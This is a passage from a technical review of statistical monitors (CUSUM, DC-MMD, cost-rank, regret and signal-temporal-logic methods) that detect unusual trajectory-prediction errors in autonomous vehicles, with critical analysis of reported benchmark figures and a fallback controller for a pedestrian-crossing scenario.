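Real prediction errors also violate the independence assumption. If each forecast covers 25 time steps, two successive ADEs share 24 of them. One brief swerve by another driver can therefore raise up to 25 errors in a row, which CUSUM counts as 25 separate pieces of evidence. The true MTFA may be much shorter than the formula predicts. Developers can instead calibrate the threshold on the highest $W$ of each normal run, as with other scores.

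### What CUSUM must know about the shift

Calculating the likelihood ratio requires the distribution of errors after a shift, which a robot's developers may not have. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Guo, Banerjee and colleagues tested how much this matters. Guo and Su have since developed two more versions of the method.

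The 2024 study used two predictors, GRIP++ and FQA, on the ApolloScape (Beijing streets), NGSIM (American highways) and nuScenes datasets. To create OOD scenes, the team slightly altered one past position of a vehicle so that the predictor's forecast got worse. A mixture of two normal distributions fit the errors well, both with and without the alteration.

The team then compared CUSUM tests that used different amounts of information but had the same MTFA. The delays below are averages over 10,000 trials with GRIP++ on the Beijing recordings.

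| Familiar errors | Shifted errors | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture known | Full mixture known | 3 steps |
| Full mixture known | Only mean and variance known | 5 steps |
| Only mean and variance known | Only mean and variance known | 8 steps |

A test that compared each error with a moving average of recent errors took 15 steps to detect the change, partly because the average soon included errors from after the change. A chi-square test took 50 steps.

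An approximate distribution works only if $W$ still tends to fall before the change and rise after it. Guo and colleagues found that this condition held in their data, but their figures for how fast $W$ rises are inconsistent. For FQA on the Beijing recordings, they give the divergence $D$ as 0.20 in one table and 1.01 in another. With a guaranteed MTFA of 1,000 steps, the delay would be about 34 steps using the first value and about 7 using the second.

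They also proposed a test for when all that is known about the shifted errors is that they are larger by at least $\kappa$. The test assumes that the whole distribution moves up by exactly $\kappa$, and it uses $\log\,[f(e-\kappa)/f(e)]$ as the evidence. They proved that, as false alarms become rarer, this choice minimises the worst delay over all shifts of $\kappa$ or more. In their demonstration, where the true shift was 2.5, the test worked with $\kappa=1$ but failed with $\kappa=5$ and $\kappa=10$.

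A calculation with normal errors shows why. If the true shift is $\eta$, the average evidence per shifted error is

$$\frac{\kappa\,(\eta-\kappa/2)}{\sigma^2}.$$

With a real shift of $\eta=2.5$ and $\sigma=1$, the average evidence per error is 2 for an assumed shift of $\kappa=1$, zero for $\kappa=5$ and −25 for $\kappa=10$. A test designed for a shift more than twice the real one therefore treats shifted errors, on average, as evidence that nothing has changed. Choosing $\kappa$ too small reduces the evidence much less. In the running example, assuming a shift of 1 m instead of 1.72 m lowers the evidence per error only from 1.48 to 1.22.

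### Low-error and high-error modes

*Dynamic Aware* (Guo and Su, 2025) interprets the two parts of the mixture as low-error and high-error modes that the predictor switches between, even in familiar traffic, as the scene becomes simpler or more complicated. With GRIP++, the high-error mode accounted for 56% of errors in Beijing, 40% on nuScenes and 52% on highways. With FQA, the shares were 21%, 22% and 57%. The modes therefore depend on the predictor as well as the place. The number of nearby agents, their speeds and the map did not reliably indicate when the predictor was switching.

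It is less clear how long a mode lasts. Guo and Su (2026) describe switching as rare on highways and frequent in cities, which fits the probabilities quoted earlier (0.15 for cars following one another and 0.91 among many pedestrians) if these are chances of switching. But a 0.91 chance of switching means that a mode lasts 1.1 steps on average, whereas they write that high-error periods typically persist for several. Their table labels the same numbers as the chance of staying in a mode, which would fit persistent modes in cities but would make switching most frequent on highways.

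A persistent high-error mode can cause false alarms. Suppose errors at a busy but familiar junction stay near 2.3 m. In the running example, each adds 0.46 to $W$, so the monitor raises an alarm after nine steps. If the high-error mode's mean of 2.3 m were known, the monitor could use that mode's distribution for $f$. Each such error would then change the sum by −0.17, and $W$ would stay near zero.

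Mode-aware CUSUM, the method in the 2025 paper, keeps a separate $W$ for each mode. At each step it estimates the current mode, computes the likelihood ratio against that mode's errors and updates that mode's $W$. Each mode also has its own threshold, which the monitor adjusts to the recent variance of the errors.

By default, the method estimates the mode from the current error alone, which can hide a real shift. In the example, the method would assign an error of 2.9 m to the high-error mode and add only 0.18 to $W$, whereas the plain test would add 1.50. An estimate that used the whole sequence of errors might avoid this, and Guo and Su suggest one for traffic where the switching pattern is known.

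On their main test, mode-aware CUSUM reached an AUROC of 93% with GRIP++ and 95% with FQA, compared with 87% and 89% for CUSUM without modes. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which averages the share of alarms that are correct over the possible thresholds, was only 0.11 with GRIP++ and 0.19 with FQA, so on average most alarms were false.

They also simulated four patterns of switching. When each mode depended only on the previous one, mode awareness reduced the delay from 12.5 to 8.2 steps and the false alarm rate from 0.18 to 0.12. If these rates are reciprocals of the MTFA, as the paper defines them, false alarms would have come every six to eight steps, at least as quickly as genuine ones. The rates are more likely to be the share of normal runs with a false alarm. The paper's text gives an 87% reduction in delay for this case, but its table shows 34%.

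The algorithm needs the full distribution of prediction errors after the shift, which developers would have to get from incident records or simulation. A 2026 revision also tests the algorithm with less knowledge of that distribution, and reports detection delays of 8.2, 9.1 and 12.4 steps for three levels of knowledge.

### Comparing pairs of errors with normal driving

The 2026 method, DC-MMD (data-driven cumulative maximum mean discrepancy), does not use a distribution of shifted errors. It measures how much recent errors differ from normal ones in any way. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*, developed the underlying test and applied it to faults in power systems. Guo and Su adapted it to trajectory prediction:

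1. From normal driving, collect pairs of successive errors $(e_{t-1},e_t)$.
2. During operation, divide the errors into blocks of $m$. A block of 50 errors contains 49 pairs.
3. When a block is full, compute the distance $D$ between its pairs and the normal pairs.
4. Update $W=\max(0,\,W+D-\zeta)$, where the offset $\zeta$ allows for chance differences, and raise an alarm if $W$ exceeds the threshold.

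Pairs of consecutive errors contain information about order that single errors do not. For example, the sequences 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 and 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 contain the same errors equally often, but consecutive errors always differ in the first sequence and are equal in four of the five pairs in the second. A monitor that uses pairs can therefore detect a change in how the modes alternate, even if the average error stays the same.

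The distance in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel $k(x,y)$, which measures the similarity of two pairs and falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart:

$$D^2=\mathbb E[k(X,X')]+\mathbb E[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(X,Y)].$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are random pairs from the block, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random normal pairs. If both sets have the same distribution, a pair from the block is on average as similar to a normal pair as two normal pairs are to each other, so the terms cancel. If the distributions differ, the last term is smaller and $D$ is positive.

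The developers do not need to know what the shifted errors will look like, but the shift must produce a distance larger than $\zeta$. They must also choose a block length. Guo and Su tried 25, 50, 75 and 100 steps and kept 50 because it performed best in their experiments, so their results may be slightly optimistic for a different kind of shift.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the MTFA is at least $m\,e^{qb}$, where $b$ is the threshold and $q$ is a positive constant. The delay grows at most in proportion to $mb$. As with ordinary CUSUM, false alarms become exponentially rarer as the delay increases. For this to hold, $\zeta$ must be larger than the distance that normal blocks show by chance. The proof uses an upper bound on that distance. For blocks of 50, this bound is at least 0.20 even if the normal distribution is known exactly.

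Guo and Su set $\zeta$ to 0.05, which they describe as the average distance of normal blocks. $D-\zeta$ would then average zero in normal driving, but the test requires a negative average, so the proof does not cover their experiments. The monitor may still work well, but developers would have to measure its false alarms instead of taking the MTFA from the theorem.

### The 2026 comparison

Guo and Su compared DC-MMD with five other methods on highway (NGSIM), mixed urban (nuScenes) and unstructured urban (ApolloScape) recordings. Each cell gives the results for the three datasets in that order, with GRIP++ as the predictor.

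| Method | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| DC-MMD | 93%, 89%, 84% | 24%, 31%, 39% |
| Mode-aware CUSUM | 88%, 82%, 77% | 36%, 43%, 51% |
| Mixture-model CUSUM | 85%, 79%, 73% | 41%, 48%, 56% |
| Classical CUSUM | 82%, 76%, 69% | 44%, 52%, 61% |
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 74%, 69%, 62% | 57%, 65%, 73% |
| Likelihood | 71%, 64%, 58% | 62%, 71%, 78% |

DC-MMD performed best in every case, and all four sequential methods did better than the two that judge each error separately. Every method received only the sequence of prediction errors, but the latent mixture normally uses the predictor's internal representation of a scene, so these results are not a fair test of it.

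In unstructured traffic, even DC-MMD flagged 39% of the normal cases when set to catch 95% of the OOD ones. Guo and Su do not specify whether a case is a step, a block or a whole scene, so these percentages cannot be converted into alarms per hour.

They also tested errors with heavy tails, where very large errors occur more often than a normal distribution predicts. Such errors can cause false alarms in likelihood-ratio tests. In the running example, a single error of 8 m adds 10.3 to $W$, which is enough to trigger an alarm. Developers would have to raise the threshold to keep false alarms rare, and that would lengthen the detection delay. In DC-MMD, the same error affects only two of the 49 pairs in a block, and the kernel limits how much each pair can contribute.

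The test drew the errors from a normal distribution and two heavier-tailed ones, Laplace and Student-t, and held the MTFA constant. These are the reported delays in steps:

| Method | Normal | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-MMD | 17.5 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| Mode-aware CUSUM | 26.9 | 32.0 | 34.4 |
| Mixture-model CUSUM | 36.2 | 43.4 | 47.0 |
| Classical CUSUM | 41.4 | 57.1 | 62.9 |

Detection delay increased by 17% and 18% for DC-MMD, and by 38% and 52% for classical CUSUM. (The paper's text gives 6% and 9% for DC-MMD, which does not match its table.) With Laplace errors, mode-aware CUSUM's delay increased by 19%, almost the same as DC-MMD's, so the kernel method is more robust than mode-aware CUSUM mainly when the errors have the heaviest tails.

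In a separate experiment where the shift was unknown, DC-MMD took 16.7 steps to detect it, and the 2024 test that assumes only a minimum shift took 16.4. The simpler test may therefore be just as good if developers can specify the smallest shift that matters. The argument for using DC-MMD is stronger when the shift might change the order or spread of errors without raising their average, but the comparison did not isolate such shifts.

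### How long is a delay of 17.5 steps?

Guo and Su state that a 50-step block lasts about five seconds, at ten steps per second, so a delay of 17.5 steps would be 1.75 seconds. However, their algorithm can raise an alarm only at the end of a block. If a change comes just after a block begins, the alarm cannot come for almost 50 steps, so the worst-case delay cannot be 17.5 steps. Even for a change at a random moment, the wait for the end of the block averages about 25 steps.

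The MTFA for this test has the same problem. Guo and Su give it as about 2, with no unit. The unit can't be steps, because the first possible alarm comes after 50 steps.

Both numbers may be in blocks. The delay would then be about 875 steps, or nearly a minute and a half, but false alarms would come every two blocks, long before most genuine ones. The experiments may instead have used a sliding window, which the paper mentions in a note on the computation required, and updated the distance at every step. A delay of 17.5 steps would then be possible. The MTFA could be a base-10 logarithm, which would make it 100 steps, or ten seconds. The 2026 revision of the mode-aware paper lists false alarm times in this form. But the test with an unknown shift used an MTFA of about 1, which would then mean about ten steps, less than the 16.7-step delay.

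No single interpretation fits all the reported numbers. The delays can be used to rank the methods if they all use the same unit, but they do not show how many seconds of warning a car would get.

The length of a step is also uncertain. Positions in the nuScenes recordings are annotated only twice a second, so a 20-second scene has about 40 of them, too few to fill one block. Guo and Su may have interpolated positions to reach ten per second. At the annotated rate, 17.5 steps would last almost nine seconds.

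### Late errors and artificial shifts

The robot also has to wait a whole forecast period before it can compute each ADE. In the 2024 study, this period was 6 steps on the Beijing recordings, 12 steps (six seconds) on nuScenes and 25 steps on highways. When the input misleads the predictor, as in these tests, this wait adds to the detection test's own delay, and the car keeps moving towards any danger while it waits.

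The wait is shorter if an agent suddenly does something that earlier forecasts did not allow for. In the simulated crossing, the pedestrian turns and runs. Half a second later, they are 2.3 m from the position forecast half a second before the turn. The ADE of that one-second forecast is only 0.6 m, because its first half was correct. The ADE of a five-second forecast ending at the same moment would be about 0.1 m. A monitor for sudden behaviour should therefore use short forecasts or the final error, although the final error of a long forecast varies more in normal traffic.

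The shifts in these benchmarks are artificial and small. In the 2026 comparison, Guo and Su moved points on recorded trajectories by up to 1 m, and by 0.5 m on average, while keeping speed and acceleration within three standard deviations of the training data. They adapted the procedure from attacks designed to make predictors fail, and the average error rose by 148%. In these tests, the monitors could detect a large increase in error that an observer might not expect from the motion. The tests did not measure how often real unusual behaviour causes such an increase, or how quickly the monitors would respond to a person running at a car.

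Sequential tests also need an agent to stay in view long enough. With the highway settings, a vehicle would have to be visible for 15 steps of history, 25 steps of forecast and 50 steps of errors before DC-MMD could complete its first block. At ten steps per second this takes about nine seconds, longer than many pedestrians spend near a passing car. A robot could combine errors from successive agents into one sequence, which would work for changes that affect everyone, such as snow or an unfamiliar city. But one person's strange behaviour would then contribute only a few errors to the block, and the monitor could easily miss it.

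## Detecting only the departures that affect the robot's plan

Sequential tests add up prediction errors regardless of their direction. The robot needs to respond when a neighbouring car unexpectedly cuts into its lane, but not when the car turns away. Both movements can produce the same displacement error and, if the forecast was symmetric, the same likelihood score.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured the effect of such differences in a small simulated world where they could control the errors exactly. An agent on a grid had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 numbers that described the world affected the best plan, and the other six described distractors. Across 55 prediction models, total prediction error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with planning success, compared with −0.84 for error on the six numbers that affected the plan.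 The agent reached the goal in 97% of runs with one model and 37% with another, although the models' total errors differed by 1%.

Relevance also depended on the task. When one of the distractors indicated which of two goals was safe, the ranking of the models reversed. Similarly, in traffic, a neighbour that turns away does matter if the robot is about to turn the same way.

### Ranking the observed cost among predicted costs

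Farid and colleagues judge a prediction error by its effect on the planner's cost, a number that is higher the worse a situation is for the robot. Their cost is a weighted sum of seven terms, which cover time to collision, closeness to other agents, progress to the goal, distance from the intended path, speed, comfort and reversing. The monitor works as follows:

1. The predictor draws $M$ possible futures for each surrounding agent. The planner needs these samples anyway.
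2. For each step of the forecast, the monitor takes the cost of the robot's plan in every sampled future and sorts these $M$ predicted costs.
3. When that step arrives, the monitor computes the observed cost from the positions that the agents have actually reached.
4. It raises an alarm if the observed cost is at least as high as all but $n$ of the predicted costs, and it names the agent responsible.

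Suppose the neighbouring car stays in its lane in every sample, and the predicted costs lie between 1.0 and 1.6. If the car cuts in, the observed cost might be 3.2, which is above every predicted cost and raises an alarm. If it turns away, the cost might fall to 0.9, which raises no alarm. A danger that was predicted also raises no alarm, because many of the sampled costs are then high too. The comparison takes less than 0.1 ms, since the planner has already computed the predicted costs.

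### What the error bounds promise

Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top share $p$ of the costs that the predictor considers possible. The monitor has only $M$ samples of those costs, so it can misjudge where the top share begins. Let $X$ be the number of samples that fall in the top share. Each sample does so with probability $p$, so $X$ has a binomial distribution. A false alarm can occur only if at most $n$ samples fall there, and a miss only if more than $n$ do:

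$$P(\text{false alarm})\le P(X\le n),\qquad P(\text{miss})\le P(X\ge n+1).$$

With $n=0$, the detector raises an alarm only when the observed cost is at least as high as every sample. For $M=59$ and $p=5\%$, the false alarm bound is then $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%, and the miss bound is 95.2%. The two bounds always sum to one because $X$ is either at most $n$ or at least $n+1$. Raising $n$ to 6 lowers the miss bound to 2.7% but raises the false alarm bound to 97.3%.

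Farid and colleagues attribute this to their analysis, not the detector, and a short calculation supports them. Both bounds describe an observed cost right at the edge of the top 5%, where it is hardest to classify. If the observed cost is exactly at the edge of the top $q$ of the predicted distribution, the monitor with 59 samples and $n=0$ raises an alarm with probability $(1-q)^{59}$. This probability is 94% when $q$ is 0.1% and 0.2% when $q$ is 10%. The monitor can therefore make few mistakes of either kind if most observed costs are far from the 5% edge.

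However, the bounds cover only mistakes due to sampling. Even with a perfect predictor, some ordinary costs are high by chance. If the observed cost is exchangeable with the 59 samples, it is the highest of the 60 with probability 1/60, so about 1.7% of ordinary checks raise an alarm. Many of these alarms are correct by the definition above, because the cost was in the top 5%, but a passenger would consider them false.

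### The 2022 test on nuPlan

Farid and colleagues tested the monitor in 260 driving scenarios from the nuPlan dataset, in which simulated traffic could react to the robot car. Trajectron++ supplied the predictions. A person who saw no costs or likelihoods looked at plots of the predicted and true paths in 2,568 prediction windows and marked the windows with errors that mattered to the car. Only 3.5% of the windows were marked, so even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false.

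| Method | AUROC | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the observed cost | 94.6% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Partial degradation test | 93.2% | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Uniform degradation test | 91.2% | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | 86.4% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Worst-case reachability | 86.2% | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood of the observed motion | 69.3% | 45.9% | 24.5% |

Greenberg and Mannor's two degradation tests check for a rise in the same planning cost over several steps. All three methods that used this cost had an AUROC above 91%, so most of the advantage seems to come from the cost rather than the ranking rule. The reachability method raises an alarm when another agent could cause a collision if it tried to. Likelihood reacts to errors of every kind, but the labels counted only relevant ones, so it was bound to raise many false alarms here.

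The false alarm and miss rates are somewhat optimistic for every method, because Farid and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. They also tested thresholds set in advance from the binomial bounds, with $p=5\%$. The version meant to keep false alarms below 5% had a false alarm rate of 3.4%, but missed 28.8% of the relevant errors. The version meant to keep misses below 5% missed 13.9% and had a false alarm rate of 4.2%.

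This does not contradict the theorem, because the person who labelled the windows defined failure differently. The theorem limits how often the monitor misses a cost in the top 5% of predictions. The best threshold on the test data corresponded to roughly the top 35%, so the labeller evidently marked many windows where the cost was only moderately surprising. An undetected relevant error with a cost in the top 20% but outside the top 5% counts as a miss in the test but not under the theorem. Farid and colleagues also attribute the result to the small share of positive windows, but there were about 90 of these, and with that many, chance alone would rarely turn a 5% miss rate into 13.9%.

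In many missed cases, the forecast was wrong but so spread out that the observed cost did not look unusual. False alarms tended to occur in otherwise normal-looking traffic when agents were very close and the predictor was confident.

Farid and colleagues also ran the methods on 3,890 windows of human driving without collisions. The likelihood-based method flagged 58.5% of them, and the cost-based methods flagged 5.4% to 6.4%. In one window that their monitor flagged, a pedestrian at a crossing moved quickly towards the car after the predictor had forecast that they would stand still.

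### Measuring failures by regret

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, compare the robot's action with the best action it could have taken had it known what the others would do. Let $R(a)$ be the reward of action $a$, given how the surrounding agents really moved, and let $\hat a$ be the action that the robot took. The regret is

$$\max_a R(a)-R(\hat a).$$

A wrong forecast that leaves the robot's choice unchanged adds no regret. Computing regret requires knowing how the other agents actually moved, so this method is for finding failures in recordings, not for warning the robot on the road.

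Rewards in different scenes may not be comparable. In one simulated scene, the predictor expected a stopped truck to accelerate, and the robot car began a lane change and collided. In another, the car swerved aggressively at an intersection to avoid traffic. The regrets were 11.4 and 11.7, although the collision was plainly the worse decision. Nakamura and colleagues therefore replace each reward with a probability,

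$$P(a)=\frac{e^{R(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{R(a')}},$$

and subtract the probability of the chosen action from that of the best one. The scores become 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

The new score separates these two scenes by how clearly the best action beats all the alternatives, not by how bad the chosen action was. By this formula, an action that is 11.4 units worse than the best has about 1/90,000 of the best action's probability. Subtracting that from the best action's probability changes almost nothing, so the scores of 0.56 and 0.34 are practically the probabilities of the best actions. Once the chosen action is several units worse than the best, making it even worse hardly changes the score, so a scrape and a severe crash could score the same.

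Nakamura and colleagues ran a planner in 96 simulated 20-second scenarios. They compared the 20 scenarios with the highest regret to the 20 with the largest average displacement error. The two sets overlapped by only 35%. In one scenario with a large displacement error, most of the error came from repeated predictions that a distant vehicle would change lanes.

The method of Farid and colleagues flagged all 96 scenarios. Nakamura and colleagues suspect a distribution shift, because the predictor was trained on real traffic in nuScenes and the simulated drivers behaved differently. If the predicted costs are wrong everywhere, nearly every observed cost can look surprising. Repeated checks may also have contributed, since each check in a 20-second scenario is another chance for a false alarm.

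They also tested the score on a small wheeled robot that met a pedestrian. The score was 0.307 when a wrong forecast led to a near-collision, 0.053 when the forecast was wrong but harmless, and 0.078 when it was right. Each value comes from a single demonstration, so the test gives no error rates.

Retraining on high-regret recordings improved the predictor. Training on the 20 scenarios with the highest regret reduced its collision cost in held-out difficult scenarios from 10.8 to 3.8. Training on 20 random scenarios reduced it only to 7.2, while training on all 76 available scenarios reduced it to 1.2. The held-out set contained just three difficult scenarios, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

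### Predicting violations of a safety rule

Developers can also write down what counts as unsafe and monitor for it directly. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, motivate this with a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. With many of the new settings, the motion became far less likely under the training distribution, yet the controller still kept the pole upright, so an alarm for unfamiliar motion would have been unnecessary.

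Their monitor uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how quantities change over time. One such rule is that the robot must stay more than $c$ metres from every other vehicle for the next five steps. The robustness value measures how comfortably the robot meets it:

$$\rho=\min_{\text{steps}}\;\min_i\; d_i-c,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to vehicle $i$. A value of 2 m means that the robot always has at least 2 m to spare, and a negative value means that it breaks the rule.

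The monitor computes this value from predicted trajectories and raises an alarm when it is smaller than a safety margin. Adaptive conformal prediction sets the margin, enlarging it after predictions that were too optimistic and slowly reducing it otherwise. Whatever the distribution shift, the share of steps at which the prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin approaches a chosen target, here 10%, in the long run. With Lin and colleagues' settings, the share over $T$ steps can exceed the target by at most $21/T$, which is 7 percentage points after 300 steps and about 2 after 1,000.

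This guarantee limits the monitor's error rate over all steps, but not its error rate on dangerous steps alone. If the robot is about to break the rule in 5% of steps, the monitor could miss every one of them and still keep its overall error rate within 10%. The share of dangerous steps it misses therefore has to be measured in tests.

In one test, Lin and colleagues added up to five vehicles to the track of a simulated race car whose controller and predictor had trained with only one other vehicle. They also tried retraining the predictor on situations where it had made large errors.

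| Safety margin | Violations caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 71% |
| Fixed, from ordinary conformal prediction | 90% | 67% |
| Adaptive | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 98% | 59% |

The adaptive margin with retraining cut the miss rate from 18% to 2%, while the share of alarms that were false rose from 29% to 41%. On average, the alarm came 4.9 steps before the violation, out of a possible five. But many of the violations may have been harmless. The rule required 5.4 m between vehicles on a track with lanes 5 m wide, so ordinary overtaking could break it. Lin and colleagues also assume that the robot has the exact position of every obstacle, which a robot on the street does not have.

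### Checking the robot's own plan

Some monitors check the planner's output instead of the predictor's. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a score for how unfamiliar the scene is with a network's estimate of the risk that the planned path will cause a collision or leave the road. It treats a plan as safe only if the scene is familiar and the estimated risk is low.

They tested this with four learned planners in nuPlan. They treated the more common half of nuPlan's 73 scenario types, which make up 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as OOD. In simulations with reacting traffic, the unfamiliarity score had an average AUROC of 82%. With a threshold that raised an alarm on 5% of familiar scenes, it missed 61% of the OOD ones. The risk estimate had an AUROC of 76% for collisions that were the robot's fault, and catching 95% of those collisions meant flagging 58% of the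 collision-free cases.

Together, the two checks caught 90.5% of the cases that Wang, Zhou and colleagues call potentially unsafe, compared with 65.7% for the better of two existing methods. However, the researchers count every OOD scene as potentially unsafe, even if the car drove through it without trouble. Familiar scenes with a bad plan, which an OOD detector alone would accept, contributed only 1.2 of the 90.5 percentage points. The researchers do not report how many false alarms the two checks raised together, but there were probably many, given the results for each check alone.

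Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether unfamiliarity predicts bad plans. They used VAD, a network that plans directly from camera images, on the nuScenes recordings. They counted a plan as failed if it averaged more than 2 m from the human driver's path over three seconds, or hit an agent that the human had avoided. Plans failed in 31% of the frames. Gaussian mixtures fitted to the network's internal features, similar to the latent mixture for trajectory predictors, predicted these failures with an AUROC of 50.0% for image features and 52.6% for features in a bird's-eye view.

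A network trained on examples of failure reached 90.0% using only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path. Adding VAD's internal planning features did not improve the result (89.0%). The test and training recordings came from the same dataset, so there may have been little novelty to detect. Still, unfamiliarity did not predict which ordinary plans would fail.

The monitors did much worse on failures that involve surrounding agents. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as passing within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian, every monitor they tried had an AUROC of about 70%. Some of the high scores for other failures came from recognising turns, where the plan's heading is often wrong. The driving command alone reached 79.5% for large heading errors, and on sharp curves every monitor was close to chance. The recorded agents could not react to the plan, so these results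 are only indirect evidence about collisions.

Other monitors do not need a separate model of failure. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) takes a vision-language-action model that reasons in words before it acts, and checks whether the path it plans matches the manoeuvre described in its reasoning. A dangerous plan can still pass if the reasoning and the path contain the same mistake.

### Does the monitor inherit the planner's blind spots?

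A monitor that uses the planner's cost cannot detect a danger that the cost leaves out. If the cost has no term for driving fast past a child at the kerb, the child will affect neither the plan nor the alarm until a collision is close. Regret has the same weakness, because Nakamura and colleagues assume that the planner's reward correctly describes good driving.

A monitor that reuses a planner's cost also inherits any errors in it, and the formulas that Farid and colleagues print show how easily such errors could create a blind spot. The time-to-collision term uses the agent that is furthest from colliding with the car, so one distant agent could hide an imminent crash. The term for closeness to other agents multiplies distance by relative speed, so it gives the highest possible cost to a car 50 m ahead at the same speed, and almost none to a car 5 m ahead that the robot is approaching at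 10 m/s. These are probably misprints, and the published code may be correct.

A cost filter can also discard early evidence. A driver weaving between lanes 60 m ahead, at the robot's own speed, has little effect on the cost until they brake, but an unfamiliarity score might rise several seconds earlier. A cost filter does not always cause this delay. In the simulated crossing, the pedestrian turns when the car is about 27 m away and they are approaching each other at 14.5 m/s, which leaves 1.9 seconds to collision. A cost term that starts to rise three seconds before a predicted collision would therefore respond as soon as the robot had measured the pedestrian's new velocity.

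Learning relevance from data may not solve the problem. When Wang, Fan and Huang estimated relevance from a learned model of their grid world, the estimates did not work well. Their learned models were also systematically wrong about rare events that decided whether a plan succeeded, which are the kind of events in which a robot most needs its monitor.

A safety rule written separately from the planner, such as a minimum distance, avoids repeating some of the planner's mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues suggest adding a detector for highly unfamiliar data, because regret estimates for some planners become unreliable there. Farid and colleagues tested a combination that raised an alarm if any of four methods did. Compared with their own monitor set for a 5% miss rate, the combination lowered the miss rate from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised the false alarm rate from 4.2% to 15.2%. With a better threshold,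 their own monitor had lower rates than the combination, at 7.9% for misses and 8.4% for false alarms.

That is weak evidence against combining methods, because three of the four used the same planning cost and so tend to miss the same departures. An unfamiliarity score would add more independent information, but it would also bring back many of the irrelevant alarms that the cost filter removes. It is therefore better suited to slowing the robot slightly than to making it brake hard.

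## Switching to a cautious controller after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the robot can respond in time without relying on the doubtful forecast. In the simulated crossing, a cautious controller takes over after each alarm. Contreras and colleagues call the whole system SODA-MPC, short for safe, out-of-distribution-adaptive model predictive control. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot computes the best plan for the next few seconds, carries out only the start of it, then replans from new observations.

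### One cycle of SODA-MPC

The car repeats this cycle every five time steps, or 0.21 seconds:

1. Give the pedestrian's last 14 positions to each of the ten networks.
2. Compute the score, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of their predictions, and compare it with the conformal threshold of 0.012.
3. If the score is no higher than the threshold, plan the rest of the run around the networks' average forecast, staying at least 2 m from each predicted position.
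4. If the score is higher, discard the forecast and plan around the pedestrian's reachable set.
5. Carry out the first five steps of the plan.

Each network has only about 2,050 parameters. The figure of 66 in the paper's main text counts only the output layer. The car has the same goal in both modes, and only the region it must avoid changes.

The reachable set contains every position that the pedestrian could reach by a given time. If the pedestrian is at $s_0$ and has a top speed of $v_{\max}$, the set after $\tau$ seconds is a circle of radius $v_{\max}\tau$. The car's planned position $x_\tau$ must therefore satisfy

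$$\lVert x_\tau-s_0\rVert\ge v_{\max}\,\tau+d$$

at every step of the plan, where $d$ is the required clearance of 2 m. This rule needs no guess about where the pedestrian wants to go. It does need a correct top speed, here 4.5 m/s. A sprinter or a cyclist can go faster, and the rule then guarantees nothing.

A car that always followed this rule would make little progress. At the start of a run, the pedestrian is about 40 m ahead and 6.3 seconds remain. The circle grows to a radius of 28 m in that time, so the first plan can take the car only about 10 m forward. The car cannot plan to overtake the pedestrian, because it needs four seconds to reach them at 10 m/s, and by then the circle has a radius of 18 m and covers the road's full 7.2 m width.

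### Results in the crossing

Contreras and colleagues ran SODA-MPC and four other controllers 20 times each, ten times with an ordinary pedestrian and ten times with one who charged at the car after 1.3 seconds. A run counted as a success if the car got past the pedestrian without a collision. Stopping until the pedestrian had crossed was safe but did not count as a success.

Two of the other controllers were parts of SODA-MPC, used alone. The remaining two, SPDE (Lindemann et al., 2023) and MARC (Muthali et al., 2023), came from earlier research and also use conformal prediction. SPDE surrounds each forecast position with a circle sized to contain a normal pedestrian 95% of the time. MARC calibrates reachable sets for a learned predictor.

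| Controller | Success with ordinary pedestrians | Charging pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts only | 70% | Collisions |
| SPDE | 60% | Collisions |
| SODA-MPC | 60% | No collisions |
| MARC | None | No collisions |
| Reachable sets only | None | No collisions |

SPDE allows for prediction errors, but it failed because its circles are based on the errors that the networks make on people behaving normally. The charging pedestrian was soon far outside those circles.

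The difference between 60% and 70% is a single run out of ten, so the trials don't show whether false alarms reduce SODA-MPC's success rate. No collisions in ten runs is good evidence that the switch usually works, but the true collision rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

These results come from the monitor with 4.4% false alarms and 91.3% detection per check. Contreras and colleagues did not test the Trajectron++ version (13.9% false alarms and 8.3% misses per whole trajectory) with the controller, because the car in that experiment followed its recorded path whatever the pedestrian did. That version also used a different score, which measures the spread of Trajectron++'s predictions for an agent within each possible future. This spread reflects the ordinary randomness of human motion as well as unfamiliarity.

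### How much a late alarm costs

A car travelling at speed $v$ that starts braking after a delay $t$, with deceleration $a$, needs a distance of

$$v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 10 m/s, with fairly hard braking of 6 m/s², the braking itself takes 8.3 m, and each half second of delay adds 5 m. At 20 m/s the braking takes 33 m, and each half second adds 10 m.

The car in the crossing had little room to spare. Suppose it is still travelling at 10 m/s when the pedestrian, 27 m away, turns and runs toward it. The monitor misses the turn at its first two checks and raises its alarm at the third, about 0.58 seconds after the turn, when the gap has shrunk to 18.6 m. The car then takes 1.7 seconds to stop and covers 8.3 m. The pedestrian covers 7.5 m in that time, which leaves 2.8 m between them.

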